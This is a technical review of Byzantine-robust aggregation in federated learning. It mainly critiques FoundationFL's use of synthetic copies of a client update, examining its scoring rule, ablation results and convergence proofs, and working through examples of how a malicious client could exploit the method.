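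Momentum also helps when the noise is skewed. *Learning from History* gives an example of a long-tailed distribution with mean 1.5 and median 1.26. A server that takes the median is wrong in every round, even with unlimited clients and no attackers. Averaging over many rounds makes the values more symmetric around 1.5, so their median is closer to the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues expect skewed noise with imbalanced data and language tasks. They think the median and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise there is nearly normal.

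They conclude that a better aggregator alone is not enough, because an attack spread over many rounds requires a defence that also uses many rounds. This also applies to new rules that have no memory. They also prove that momentum makes training converge with any aggregator that meets their definition of robustness.

Momentum cannot replace mixing, however. If honest clients use momentum on heterogeneous data, Allouah and colleagues bound the expected variance among their momentums by

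$$3\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-f}\right)\sigma^2 + 3G^2 .$$

A longer memory shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from lasting differences in the clients' data. For example, in the MNIST experiments without mixing, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell to 27% under one attack even though every client used momentum with $\beta = 0.9$.

Allouah and colleagues prove that, when momentum is combined with a robust aggregator, the expected squared gradient is at most $36\kappa G^2$ plus terms that vanish as training goes on. The batch noise $\sigma^2$ appears only in the vanishing terms. With NNM, $\kappa$ is of the order of $f/n$, so the remaining error is again of the best possible order. The theorem sets $\beta$ closer to 1 for longer training, so each client's momentum gives more weight to past gradients, but the experiments kept $\beta$ fixed.

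The remaining error comes from heterogeneity, and Karimireddy and colleagues, in their work on bucketing, look for conditions under which it disappears. They assume that honest gradients differ less and less as the model improves:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{honest}} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert^2 \le B^2\,\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

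This can hold for a model with enough parameters to fit every client's data at once, since all gradients are then zero at the best model. Training can then reach a gradient of zero despite the attackers if $B^2 < 1/(60c\alpha)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregator. With $c = 1$ and 20% malicious clients, $B^2$ must be below 1/12. The honest gradients could then differ from their mean by at most about 29% of its length, which is a strict requirement for clients with different data.

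### Variance reduction and the limits of memory

Ordinary momentum has the drawback that it averages gradients from older versions of the model. Momentum-based variance reduction corrects for this. The client computes its gradient on the same batch twice, once at the current model and once at the previous one, and sends

$$m_i^t = g_i(\theta^t) + \beta\left(m_i^{t-1} - g_i(\theta^{t-1})\right).$$

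Adding the difference between the two gradients updates the old average, so the client can average over many past steps without lagging far behind the current model. Each step requires a second gradient computation. According to *Learning from History*, this method converges at the best possible rate on non-convex problems with IID data. Researchers first developed variance reduction to speed up training without attackers, and protection against attackers is an additional benefit.

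All these results require the same clients to be malicious throughout training. If attackers can change identities every round, the lower bound for methods without memory applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which is realistic for hospitals but much less so for an app that anyone can install.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulates attackers that change identity less often. Three clients train a model with momentum for 3,000 rounds, during which the malicious client changes 999, 90 or 45 times. The model drifts towards poor solutions, and drifts further under stronger attacks. It drifts because a client's momentum still contains malicious gradients after the client stops attacking. If the attacker switches clients quickly enough, all three momentums are biased at once, and no aggregator can recover the honest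 direction.

Centred clipping often uses the previous round's aggregated momentum as its reference point, which the server broadcasts to all clients. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* presents an attack that uses this broadcast momentum to place malicious updates where clipping does not stop them. The attack undermines the combination of momentum and centred clipping, which had done well against the *A Little Is Enough* attack.

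In many large federations, only a random sample of clients takes part in each round. This causes two further problems. A phone that takes part in one round in ten needs about 100 rounds to collect ten gradients, and the model changes a lot in that time. The sample may also lack an honest majority. If the server draws ten clients from 100, of whom 20 are malicious, at least half the sample is malicious in about 2.5% of rounds. Standard aggregators have no guarantees in those rounds, with or without mixing.

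In *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, Malinovskii (2026) claims to prove that robustness and partial participation are compatible. His method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, combines variance reduction with clipping of the differences between successive gradients, which limits how far a round with a malicious majority can move the model.

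## Adding synthetic updates made by the server

FoundationFL keeps the client updates unchanged and adds more updates to them, whereas bucketing and NNM replace the client updates with averages, and momentum changes what clients send. In each round, the server picks one client's update, adds many copies of it to the set, and applies the trimmed mean or the median to the enlarged set. Fang and colleagues call these copies synthetic updates. They differ from the synthetic data that the server uses to detect malicious clients in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025).

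Fang and colleagues want a model that withstands attacks and is as accurate as FedAvg's when there are none, and a defence that adds no communication and little computation. They reject trusted references because these require clean data.

### One round of FoundationFL

After the $n$ client updates arrive, the server takes four steps:

1. For each parameter $k$, it records the largest and the smallest value that any client sent. These values form two vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$:

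$$g_{\max}[k] = \max_i g_i[k], \qquad g_{\min}[k] = \min_i g_i[k].$$

2. It gives each client a score, the distance from the client's update to the nearer of these two vectors:

$$s_i = \min\big(\lVert g_i - g_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert g_i - g_{\min}\rVert\big).$$

3. It selects the client $i^*$ with the highest score and makes $m$ copies of that client's update. By default $m = n/2$.
4. It applies the trimmed mean or the median to all $n+m$ updates:

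$$\hat g = \mathrm{Agg}(g_1, \dots, g_n, \underbrace{g_{i^*}, \dots, g_{i^*}}_{m\ \text{copies}}).$$

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the server aggregates 150 updates. The trimmed mean still uses $c = f$, so it drops 20 values at each end and averages the other 110. The server doesn't have to store the copies, because a weighted median or weighted trimmed mean gives the same result if client $i^*$ counts $m+1$ times and every other client counts once.

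Fang and colleagues assume that the server is secure, so the attacker cannot see the synthetic updates. This secrecy offers little protection because the four steps involve no randomness. Under their threat model, the attacker can know the rule and every client's update, and can therefore work out which update the server will copy.

In the five-client example from the first section, where the malicious client sends (3, 3), the maximum vector is (3, 3) and the minimum vector is (0.8, 0.8).

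| Update | Distance to the maximum | Distance to the minimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.83 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (1.2, 1.2) | 2.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 3.11 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0.9) | 2.83 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 3.11 | 0 |

The server selects (1.2, 1.2). With $m = 2$ copies, the first coordinates are 0.8, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 3, and their median is 1.2. The median of the second coordinates is also 1.2, so the coordinate-wise median moves from (1.1, 1.0) to (1.2, 1.2). The trimmed mean with $c = 1$ moves from about (1.1, 1.03) to (1.14, 1.10). Both move further from the honest mean of (1.025, 0.975).

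The copies hurt here because the attacker has stretched the range upwards, so the update furthest from both ends is the highest honest one. If the malicious client sends (−3, −3) instead, the server copies the lowest honest update, (0.8, 0.8). This example shows how the method works, but a single round with two parameters doesn't predict the outcome of training.

### Which update scores highest

The trimmed mean and the median are meant to remove extreme values, so the score is intended to make the server copy the least extreme update. It does this for a single parameter, where the value closest to the middle of the range scores highest, but with several parameters it can do the opposite.

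The conference slides by Fang and colleagues illustrate the first step with three clients and four parameters:

| Client | Update | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5, 0.8, 0.9) | 1.17 |
| 3 | (1.6, 0.4, 1.2, 0.3) | 1.25 |

The slides omit the scores and continue on the assumption that the server copies client 2. The scores calculated from the formula would make the server copy client 3 instead, even though each of client 3's values is the largest or smallest in its column. Client 3's low values put it far from the maximum vector, and its high values put it far from the minimum vector.

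The effect is general. Suppose each of $d$ parameters ranges from $-h$ to $h$. An update in the middle of every range has a score of $h\sqrt d$. An update with half of its parameters at $h$ and the other half at $-h$ has a score of about $1.41h\sqrt d$, so the server would prefer it. Malicious updates in the Trim attack look much like this, because the attack pushes each parameter to the end of its range that opposes honest training, and honest training raises some parameters and lowers others.

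The paper's wording adds to the doubt. Just before the formula, it describes a higher score as a sign that an update is more likely to be malicious, but it then selects the update with the highest score. The experiments also raise doubt about which update the server copied.

### Variance and the effect of copies

Fang and colleagues argue that attackers exploit the differences among honest updates, and that adding copies lowers the variance of the whole set. Outliers should then have less influence. As evidence, they report that under the Trim attack on MNIST, the mean variance was 3.39 with the median alone and 0.41 with FoundationFL.

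Copying cannot produce a fall of that size by itself. If the clients' values for a parameter have mean $\bar g$ and variance $V$, then adding $m$ copies of a value $x$ changes the variance to

$$\frac{n}{n+m}\,V + \frac{nm}{(n+m)^2}\,(x-\bar g)^2 .$$

The second term is never negative, so with $m = n/2$ at least two thirds of the variance remains. Copies could therefore reduce a variance of 3.39 to 2.26 at best. An illustration in the slides matches the formula well, with the standard deviation falling from 2.80 to 2.29, which reduces the variance by one third.

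The rest of the fall in variance from 3.39 to 0.41 probably comes from the training itself. The two figures are from separate training runs, one of which ended with 23% error and the other with 5%. A model that fits the data well produces small gradients, which differ less from one another. The Trim attack places its values just outside the honest range, so those values move closer as the range narrows. Most of the fall in variance is therefore likely a result of the defence working, which makes it weak evidence about why the defence works.

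Lower variance also does not reliably indicate better accuracy. In the five-client example, the copies reduce the variance of the first coordinate by 27% but leave the median more than three times as far from the honest mean as it was without them. Copies concentrate the set around the chosen update, even if that update is far from the honest mean, and they add no new information about that mean. NNM also reduces variance, but by combining information from many clients.

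Copies can still help in another way, by moving the aggregate closer to the honest mean on average. In the earlier example of the Trim attack with 20 malicious clients among 100, the median alone is about $0.32\sigma$ below the honest mean in every round, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest values. If the server adds 50 copies of a randomly chosen honest update, the median of the 150 values equals that client's value when it lies between $1.53\sigma$ below the honest mean and $0.49\sigma$ above it, and otherwise equals the nearer of these two limits. Averaged over possible choices of client, the median is then about $0.17\sigma$ below the honest mean, roughly half the earlier shift. For the trimmed mean, the average shift falls from $0.42\sigma$ to about $0.24\sigma$.

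The copies make the median noisier in a single round, raising its typical error from $0.32\sigma$ to about $0.70\sigma$, because the result now follows one client. They therefore make aggregation worse by any measure based on a single round, including $(f, \kappa)$-robustness. But independent noise partly cancels over many rounds, while a constant shift accumulates, so after about seven rounds the accumulated error is smaller with copies than without.

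This explanation differs from the one Fang and colleagues give, and it holds only if the chosen client's deviations are independent from round to round. If the server keeps choosing a client with unusual data, the deviation accumulates as an attacker's would. The explanation does fit one of their results without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, adding copies lowered the median's error from 23% to 18%, which equals FedAvg's error. When honest values are skewed, the median is biased in the same direction every round, and following a different client each round would reduce that bias.

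### Testing the parts separately

Fang and colleagues tested each part of the method on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In one variant, the server used the selected update alone. In another, it added the copies but took a plain average. Two other variants replaced the copies with random updates. For each parameter, the server drew 50 values from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the values it had received, and then applied the trimmed mean or the median.

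The table gives error rates in per cent. In the Gaussian attack, malicious clients send random vectors with a variance of 200 in each parameter. In the Scaling attack, they train a backdoor into their models and then enlarge their updates.

| Variant | No attack | Flipped labels | Gaussian | Trim | Krum | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected update alone | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 91 | 12 | 8 | 91 |
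| Copies, plain average | 5 | 14 | 87 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 46 |
| Random updates, trimmed mean | 5 | 11 | 91 | 91 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 91 |
| Random updates, median | 5 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 5 | 14 | 14 | 91 |

The full method, with copies and a robust rule, kept the error between 5% and 7% in all of these tests, so each part contributes.

Using the selected update alone fails under the Krum and Scaling attacks, with an error of 91%, so the server must often have selected a malicious update. The convergence proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that synthetic updates come from clean data. Without an attack, using the selected update alone raises the error by three percentage points, because the server discards the other 99 clients' updates.

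The copies helped even with a plain average. They reduced FedAvg's error from 90% to 7% under the Min-Max attack, from 90% to 8% under Min-Sum, and from 32% to 12% under Trim. In all three cases, the plain average with copies had a lower error than the median without them. If the server copies an honest update, the malicious share of the inputs falls from 20% to 13%, and this alone seems to have been enough against malicious updates of moderate size. Under the Gaussian attack, the error was still 87%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to extreme values in the synthetic updates. A simpler explanation is that the 20 original malicious updates are still in the average, where nothing limits their size.

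Random updates failed badly, and in several cases they were worse than adding nothing. Under the Trim attack, the trimmed mean had an error of 27% alone and 91% with random updates. Part of the reason is that their distribution centres on the plain average, which a single malicious client can move anywhere. They also don't reduce the variance, because the server draws them with the same variance as the values it received. These results are consistent with the paper's rationale, but they don't separate the effects of lower variance and a better centre. A test with random updates drawn tightly around the median would have done so.

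The results with random updates are also erratic. With flipped labels, the error was 11% with the trimmed mean and 90% with the median, but on a second network with fewer layers, it was 91% with the trimmed mean and 16% with the median. Differences this large suggest that training with random updates is unstable, so a single result is weak evidence about either rule.

One result in the table is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. Under the Gaussian attack, the random malicious vectors are much larger than the honest updates, so they alone determine the maximum and minimum vectors. If $s$ is the standard deviation of their entries, the largest of 20 such values is typically about $1.9s$. An honest update is close to zero by comparison and scores about $1.94s\sqrt d$, while a malicious one scores about $2.16s\sqrt d$ because its own random entries add to the distance. With more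 than 100,000 parameters in the network, chance hardly affects this ranking.

A server that copies the update with the highest score should therefore copy a malicious one in almost every round. A model trained on the selected update alone would then be trained on pure noise and could not reach an error of 8%. The trimmed mean could not reach the reported 5% either, because trimming 20 values at each end would leave at least 30 of the 50 malicious copies in the average.

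The simplest explanation is that the experiments selected the update with the lowest score. This would fit the remark that a high score is a sign of malice and the low error under the Trim attack. However, it contradicts the formula, the pseudocode and the slides, and it would create a different weakness. If an attacker's update exceeds every honest value in every parameter, it is the maximum vector, so it scores zero and the server would copy it. In the five-client example, (3, 3) would tie for selection. Until someone settles this from the code, the ablations are better evidence for copying some honest update than for the published way of choosing it.

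### How many copies

Fang and colleagues varied the number of copies and report that FoundationFL needs it to be between 10% and 60% of the number of clients. Malicious clients keep too much influence if there are fewer copies, and the copies outweigh the other honest updates if there are more.

For the median, one can work out what this range means. When nobody attacks, the median with copies equals the chosen client's value wherever that value lies between the quantiles

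$$\frac{n-m}{2n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n+m}{2n}$$

of the clients' values, and otherwise it equals the nearer quantile. With 10% copies, the result stays between the 45th and 55th percentiles, so it is almost the plain median. With the default of 50%, the server in effect takes one client's update and limits each parameter to the middle half of the clients' values. At 100%, the copies and the original form a majority, and the result is the chosen update itself, with no protection if it is malicious.

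The upper end of the reported range fits this explanation, but the lower end is more puzzling. Under the Trim attack, ten copies of a random honest update would reduce the median's average shift only from $0.32\sigma$ to $0.28\sigma$. If such a small change is enough to protect the model, either some other effect must be contributing or the undefended median was already close to recovering.

### Unknown numbers of attackers and the cost

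The trimmed mean needs a value for $c$, but a real server doesn't know how many clients are malicious. Fang and colleagues tried two solutions on MNIST. In the first, they set $c = 30$ when the true number was 10 or 20, and the error stayed between 5% and 7% under all seven attacks. The copies leave more values to average when $c$ is set too high. Trimming 30 values at each end would leave 40 of 100 client updates, but it leaves 90 values once 50 copies are added, although the paper gives the remaining number as 40.

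In the second solution, the server estimates $c$ in every round. It measures the angles between all pairs of updates, divides the clients into two groups with K-means clustering, and sets $c$ to the size of the smaller group. The error was between 5% and 8%. K-means always finds two groups, even if nobody attacks, so the server will sometimes trim honest clients. That is fairly harmless, but underestimating the number of attackers would be worse, and an attacker could try to cause it by making malicious updates resemble honest ones. Fang and colleagues did not test a value of $c$ below the true number. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't use $c$, and the default number of copies depends only on $n$.

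FoundationFL adds little computation and doesn't change what clients send. The server computes the two extreme vectors and two distances per client, which takes time proportional to $nd$, whereas Krum and NNM compare all pairs of clients, which takes time proportional to $n^2d$. The server then has to sort 150 values per parameter instead of 100, or use weights. Over 2,000 rounds on MNIST, Fang and colleagues measured only slightly more computation than for FedAvg. Computing the pairwise angles to estimate $c$ would add to this.

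### Copies with other aggregators

The FoundationFL paper contradicts itself on whether the method extends beyond the trimmed mean and the median. It reports in its experiments that the method transfers well to Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME, but its list of limitations restricts the method to coordinate-wise rules, and its conclusion leaves Krum to future work.

The next table compares the errors, in per cent, of these three rules on MNIST without and with copies.

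| Rule | No attack | Trim | Krum | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 → 7 | 10 → 7 | 90 → 85 | 11 → 8 | 11 → 8 |
| FoolsGold | 9 → 6 | 37 → 13 | 12 → 6 | 25 → 8 | 22 → 8 |
| FLAME | 7 → 7 | 17 → 10 | 8 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 7 → 7 |

Copies helped FLAME under the Trim attack and otherwise made little difference to it. They did not fix Krum's main weakness. Its error under the Krum attack was 85%, which means the model had learned almost nothing. Copies did not help there because Krum returns the update with the closest neighbours, and a copied update has 50 neighbours at distance zero. With 150 inputs and $f = 20$, Krum counts the 128 nearest neighbours, so the copied update has a large advantage and will usually be chosen unless it is very far from the rest. The selection step therefore largely determines Krum's output, and that step also failed under the Krum attack when the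 server used its result alone.

The improvement with FoolsGold is surprising for the opposite reason. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose past updates are similar to one another. If the server treats each of the 50 identical copies as a client, FoolsGold should give them all a weight of zero, so they should have no effect. The paper does not explain how it handled this. It therefore seems safer to rely on the stated limitation to coordinate-wise rules than on this result.

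### A strengthened rule or a new one

Fang and colleagues conclude that designing new aggregation rules is unnecessary. Whether FoundationFL supports this conclusion depends partly on whether it is itself a new rule.

FoundationFL can be seen as a strengthened old rule because its last step is still the ordinary trimmed mean or median. A server that already runs either one can keep its code and add a short function before it. *ByzFL* (2025), a library for testing defences, also separates the two steps, providing NNM, bucketing and two kinds of clipping as pre-aggregation modules that a user can combine with any aggregator. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) likewise classifies defences by whether the server processes updates before or after aggregating them. Gong and colleagues place FoundationFL among "augmented defenses", which prepare the updates for an existing rule. They found that it gave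 no real protection against their attack on ranking-based training.

FoundationFL can also be read as a new aggregation rule, because it turns the client updates of a round into one update and can give a different result from the median. On the five-client example, the two return (1.2, 1.2) and (1.1, 1.0). FoundationFL also has its own parameter, $m$, and a scoring step that attackers can target, and it needed its own convergence theorems. For NNM, there is a proof that the guarantee of any robust rule applied after it carries over. There is no such proof for copying one update, and if the server copies a malicious update, the number of malicious inputs can far exceed $f$.

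Other researchers treat FoundationFL as a competitor in its own right. *FedGraM* (2025) compares its method with FoundationFL, Krum, Bulyan, FLTrust and FLAME. FedGraM also shows how arbitrary it is to separate new rules from strengthened old ones. Its server runs every client's model on a small dataset, discards the 30% whose internal representations look most suspicious, and averages the rest. The paper presents this as a new aggregation method, but also describes it as a detection step that works with any aggregator. Against an attack designed to evade the detection step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22% with plain averaging after that step and 72% with the trimmed mean.

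Fang and colleagues also apply their distinction inconsistently. They count Bulyan among the newer, advanced rules, although they describe it as selecting updates with Krum and then taking the median. If selecting some updates before taking the median makes a new rule, repeating one of them arguably does too. No robust rule since FedAvg would be new if adding a step to an existing rule didn't count, because even the trimmed mean can be described as a filter followed by FedAvg.

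The second reading is more accurate mathematically, because a guarantee for the median does not cover the median of a set that the server has altered. The first describes the engineering well, and it makes the claim in the paper's title narrower and easier to test. The claim becomes that a server without clean data can get enough protection by adding a step that takes little computation before its existing aggregation rule.

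## What FoundationFL's convergence proof covers

Fang and colleagues prove that a model trained with FoundationFL ends up close to the best possible model despite attackers. Their proof is for a server that computes the synthetic updates from its own clean data, but in their algorithm the server copies a client's update instead. The proof therefore does not cover rounds in which the server copies a malicious update, and in those rounds the copies can do more harm than good.

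### The two theorems

There is one theorem for the trimmed mean and one for the median, and both have the same form. If $\theta^*$ is the model with the lowest loss, then after $T$ rounds, with probability close to 1,

$$\lVert \theta^T - \theta^* \rVert \le \left(1 - \frac{\mu}{\mu + L}\right)^T \lVert \theta^0 - \theta^* \rVert + \frac{2B}{\mu}.$$

The first term is what remains of the initial distance to the best model, and it shrinks towards zero. The second term is a permanent error that depends on $B$, the bound on how far the server's aggregate can lie from the true gradient in any round.

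Both theorems make three assumptions about the loss:

- It is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction.
- It is smooth, with $L$ limiting how fast its gradient changes.
- The parameter space is bounded, so no two permitted models are more than a distance $D$ apart.

A further assumption limits extreme gradient values. For the trimmed mean, every partial derivative must be sub-exponential with parameter $\rho$, which makes large deviations exponentially rare. For the median, the gradient's variance must be at most $\sigma^2$ and its expected squared length at most $\zeta$.

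Let $N$ be the size of the largest dataset and $\delta > 0$ a safety margin. The theorem for the trimmed mean requires $f \le c \le (\tfrac12 - \delta)(n+m)$, and its $B$ is of the order of

$$\frac{\rho d}{\delta}\left(\frac{c}{(n+m)\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{(n+m)N}}\right)\sqrt{\log\big((n+m)LDN\big)} .$$

The two fractions in the large brackets correspond to the bias that attackers introduce and the averaging noise in the optimal rate of Yin and colleagues. Both fractions shrink as clients hold more data.

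The theorem for the median requires

$$\frac{f}{n+m} + \epsilon \le \frac12 - \delta, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{0.4748\,\zeta}{\sqrt N} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log\big(1+(n+m)LDN\big)}{n+m-f}},$$

and then, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

$$B = \frac{2\sqrt2}{(n+m)N} + \frac{2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma}{\sqrt N}\left(\frac{f}{n+m} + \epsilon\right)\exp\left(\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\big)^2\right).$$

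### How the proof works

In the proof, each honest client sends the gradient of the loss on its data, and the server takes a step of size $1/L$ against the aggregate $g^t$. The new distance to the best model is then at most

$$\Big\lVert \theta^t - \tfrac1L \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^t) - \theta^* \Big\rVert + \tfrac1L \big\lVert g^t - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^t) \big\rVert .$$

The first part is the distance that would remain after a step along the true gradient. Strong convexity and smoothness guarantee that such a step multiplies the old distance by at most $1 - \mu/(\mu+L)$. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $L$, this factor is about 0.91, and less than 1% of the initial distance remains after 50 rounds.

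The second part is at most $B/L$. Each round adds an error of up to this size, and later rounds shrink it, so a geometric series bounds the total error. The series sums to at most $\frac{B}{L}\cdot\frac{\mu+L}{\mu}$, which is no more than $2B/\mu$ because $\mu \le L$.

This part of the argument is standard. The difficult part is deriving the value of $B$, and Fang and colleagues omit that proof. They refer to Yin and colleagues' analysis of the trimmed mean and median, with $n+m$ in place of the number of clients.

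Clients use the same data in every round, so the current model already depends on that data and the gradients are not a fresh sample. Yin and colleagues therefore prove that the aggregate is accurate at all permitted models at once. They cover the parameter space with a fine grid, bound the error at each grid point, and use smoothness to extend the bound to the models in between. The space has to be bounded to keep the grid finite. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which produces the term $d\log(\cdot)$.

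For the median, the proof also requires each client's gradient to be nearly normally distributed, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. A client's gradient is an average over its examples, so it approaches a normal distribution as the dataset grows. The constant 0.4748 comes from a theorem on how fast this happens.

In Yin and colleagues' method, the server also moves the model back into the permitted region whenever an update takes it outside. FoundationFL doesn't make this correction, so its proof holds only if the model stays inside the region without it.

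### What the borrowed bounds require

Yin and colleagues assume that every client draws the same number of examples from one distribution. Fang and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the clients' pooled data follow the same distribution as the server's clean data, but this condition is not enough for their theorems.

FoundationFL's convergence theorems hold only if all honest clients draw from the same distribution, although Fang and colleagues designed it for heterogeneous data. An example with one parameter and no attackers shows why. Of 100 clients, 85 have the loss $\frac12\theta^2$ and 15 have the loss $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$, so the best model is 0.15. If the server adds 50 clean updates that all point to 0.15, the 85 clients are still a majority of the 150 inputs, so the median leads the model to 0. The trimmed mean with $c = 20$ leads it to about 0.06. With a million examples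 per client, the formula for the median would guarantee an error of at most about 0.002, but the actual error is 0.15.

Using the largest dataset for $N$ causes a similar problem. If one client has a million examples and the others have 100 each, the large client shrinks the bound without making the other clients' updates any less noisy.

In the condition for the median, Fang and colleagues also replace Yin and colleagues' bound on the gradient's skewness with $\zeta$, but a short gradient can be very skewed. Suppose a partial derivative is 1 for one example in 10,000 and 0 for all others. Its expected square is only 0.0001, but its skewness is about 100. If each client has 600 examples, about 94% of clients have no such example, so the median is 0 and the parameter isn't updated. The original condition correctly excludes this case, but the version with $\zeta$ allows it.

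The choice between old and new rules depends a good deal on what is assumed about extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the gradients' variance is bounded in each direction. If a share $\alpha$ of clients is malicious, the median and the trimmed mean then have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d}$, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation in any direction and $d$ is the number of model parameters. The paper's new estimators achieve an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is smaller by a factor of about 316 for a model with 100,000 parameters.

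More parameters make the condition harder to meet, even when the tails are well behaved. The default MNIST experiment has 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with 600 examples each, and 50 synthetic updates. If $LD = 1$ and one ignores the term with $\zeta$, the condition for the median holds for a model with one parameter but not for one with two. With 100,000 parameters, fewer than the network in the experiment has, the condition would require about 13 million clients.

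This restriction comes from the original theorem, and a federation that violates it may still be safe. Yin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on ten machines, one of which used wrong labels. Accuracy was 87.4% with the median, 90.7% with the trimmed mean and 77.3% with the plain average, compared with 94.3% without an attack.

The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its $B$ grows in proportion to $d$. With 100,000 parameters and the same settings, $B$ is about $8{,}000\rho$, leaving out an unknown constant. A single honest client's gradient typically differs from the true gradient by at most $13\rho$. Unless the constant is tiny, the guarantee is far weaker than what the server would get by following one honest client.

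Strong convexity is less of a concern. Neural networks violate it, but Yin and colleagues also have results for non-convex losses, which show that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. FoundationFL's proof could have used these too.

### The assumption of clean data

Fang and colleagues' proof uses a clean dataset on the server, which they say is only for the analysis. They add that their simplifying assumptions are common in the field and may not fully reflect real conditions. To test how much the assumptions matter, they trained two convolutional networks and the larger ResNet-18. None of these has a strongly convex loss, but the team found that FoundationFL still worked.

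These experiments are useful evidence about the algorithm, but they don't extend the theorems to it. Without clean data, the theorems would be false. Suppose 50 honest clients send updates that lead to one model and 50 malicious clients send updates that lead to another. With $m = 50$ and $c = 50$, the condition for the trimmed mean holds, so the theorem guarantees a model close to the honest group's optimum. But a server that sees only the clients' updates can't know which group is honest. Fang and colleagues assume elsewhere that most clients are honest, so they don't claim to handle this case. The theorem covers it only because the server can use the clean data to choose which group to follow.

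The proof also needs more clean data than its mention of a single dataset suggests. If the server computes all $m$ synthetic updates from the whole dataset, they are identical, and averaging them does not reduce their noise. With no attackers and $c = 0$, the trimmed mean is the plain average, and a third of the weight goes to this one gradient. That gradient's error remains however many clients join, even though the theorem's bound falls to zero.

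The stated bound would require the server to have $m$ separate clean datasets. In the MNIST experiment, that means 50 sets of 600 examples, half as much data as all the clients hold together. A server with 30,000 clean examples could train the model alone, with noise of the order of $1/\sqrt{mN}$, or 0.0058. The corresponding part of the bound for FoundationFL is 0.0088. Fang and colleagues reject FLTrust because it needs clean data, but it needs only about 100 examples.

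### If the server copies a malicious update

The FoundationFL paper does not analyse this case, so the calculations that follow are not from its authors. If the selected update is malicious, the server aggregates $n+m$ updates of which $f+m$ are malicious. The median stays within the honest range only if fewer than half of the inputs are malicious, which means

$$f < \frac{n-m}{2}.$$

With 100 clients and 50 copies, $f$ must be below 25. The plain median tolerates any $f$ below 50.

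Bucketing has a similar cost: according to Wang and colleagues, buckets of two can halve the share of malicious clients that a rule withstands.

As long as $f$ is below the limit, one can prove a guarantee for the median that holds whichever update the server copies. Take 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 50 copies. At least 75 of the 150 values are greater than or equal to the median. At most 50 of these are copies and at most 20 come from malicious clients, so at least five come from honest clients. The same is true of the values less than or equal to the median. If five of 80 honest values lie at least $t$ above their mean, then $t^2$ is at most 15 times their variance, by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. In general, the median with copies is $(f, \kappa)$-robust with

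$$\kappa = \frac{n+m}{n-m-2f}.$$

| Copies | Malicious clients tolerated, of 100 | $\kappa$ with 20 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 44 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 39 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 24 | 15 |
| 60 | 19 | no bound |

Without copies, this argument gives a tighter bound for the median than the 7.1 quoted earlier. The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues bounds the squared gradient after long training by $4\kappa G^2$, which is $60G^2$ with 50 copies and $6.7G^2$ with none. Unlike the published theorems, this guarantee covers heterogeneous data and non-convex losses, and the server needs no clean data. But adding copies weakens the guarantee, and there is none with 60 copies, a number Fang and colleagues still found effective.

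The trimmed mean has no guarantee at the default setting. It discards 20 values at each end, so if all 70 malicious values lie at one end, 50 of them remain among the 110 that the server averages. To discard all 70, the server would have to set $c$ to at least 70, which would leave at most ten values.

Changing one update in the five-client example shows the difference. The honest updates are still (1, 1), (1.2, 1.2), (0.8, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.9), but the malicious client sends (3, −1) instead of (3, 3). The maximum vector becomes (3, 1.2) and the minimum vector (0.8, −1). The malicious update lies 2.2 from both, which gives it a score of 2.2. The honest updates score between 1.80 and 2.01, so the server copies the malicious one.

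With $m = 2$, the first coordinates are 0.8, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 3, 3 and 3. The trimmed mean with $c = 1$ drops 0.8 and one 3 and returns 1.86, compared with 1.1 without copies. Its second coordinate falls from 0.9 to 0.14. The result, (1.86, 0.14), is about twice as far from the honest mean as the plain average of the five original updates, (1.42, 0.58). The median moves from (1.1, 0.9) to (1.2, 0.8), which is at the edge of the honest range.

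If the malicious client sends (300, −298), the server copies it again. The median is still (1.2, 0.8), but the trimmed mean moves to about (121, −119). The copies therefore give a single malicious client unlimited influence on the trimmed mean, which would otherwise have discarded its update.

### Whether an attacker can predict the copies

Fang and colleagues' threat model gives an attacker enough knowledge to calculate the scores, even though they treat the synthetic updates as secret. The attacker can therefore test malicious updates until one would be selected, and then send that one.

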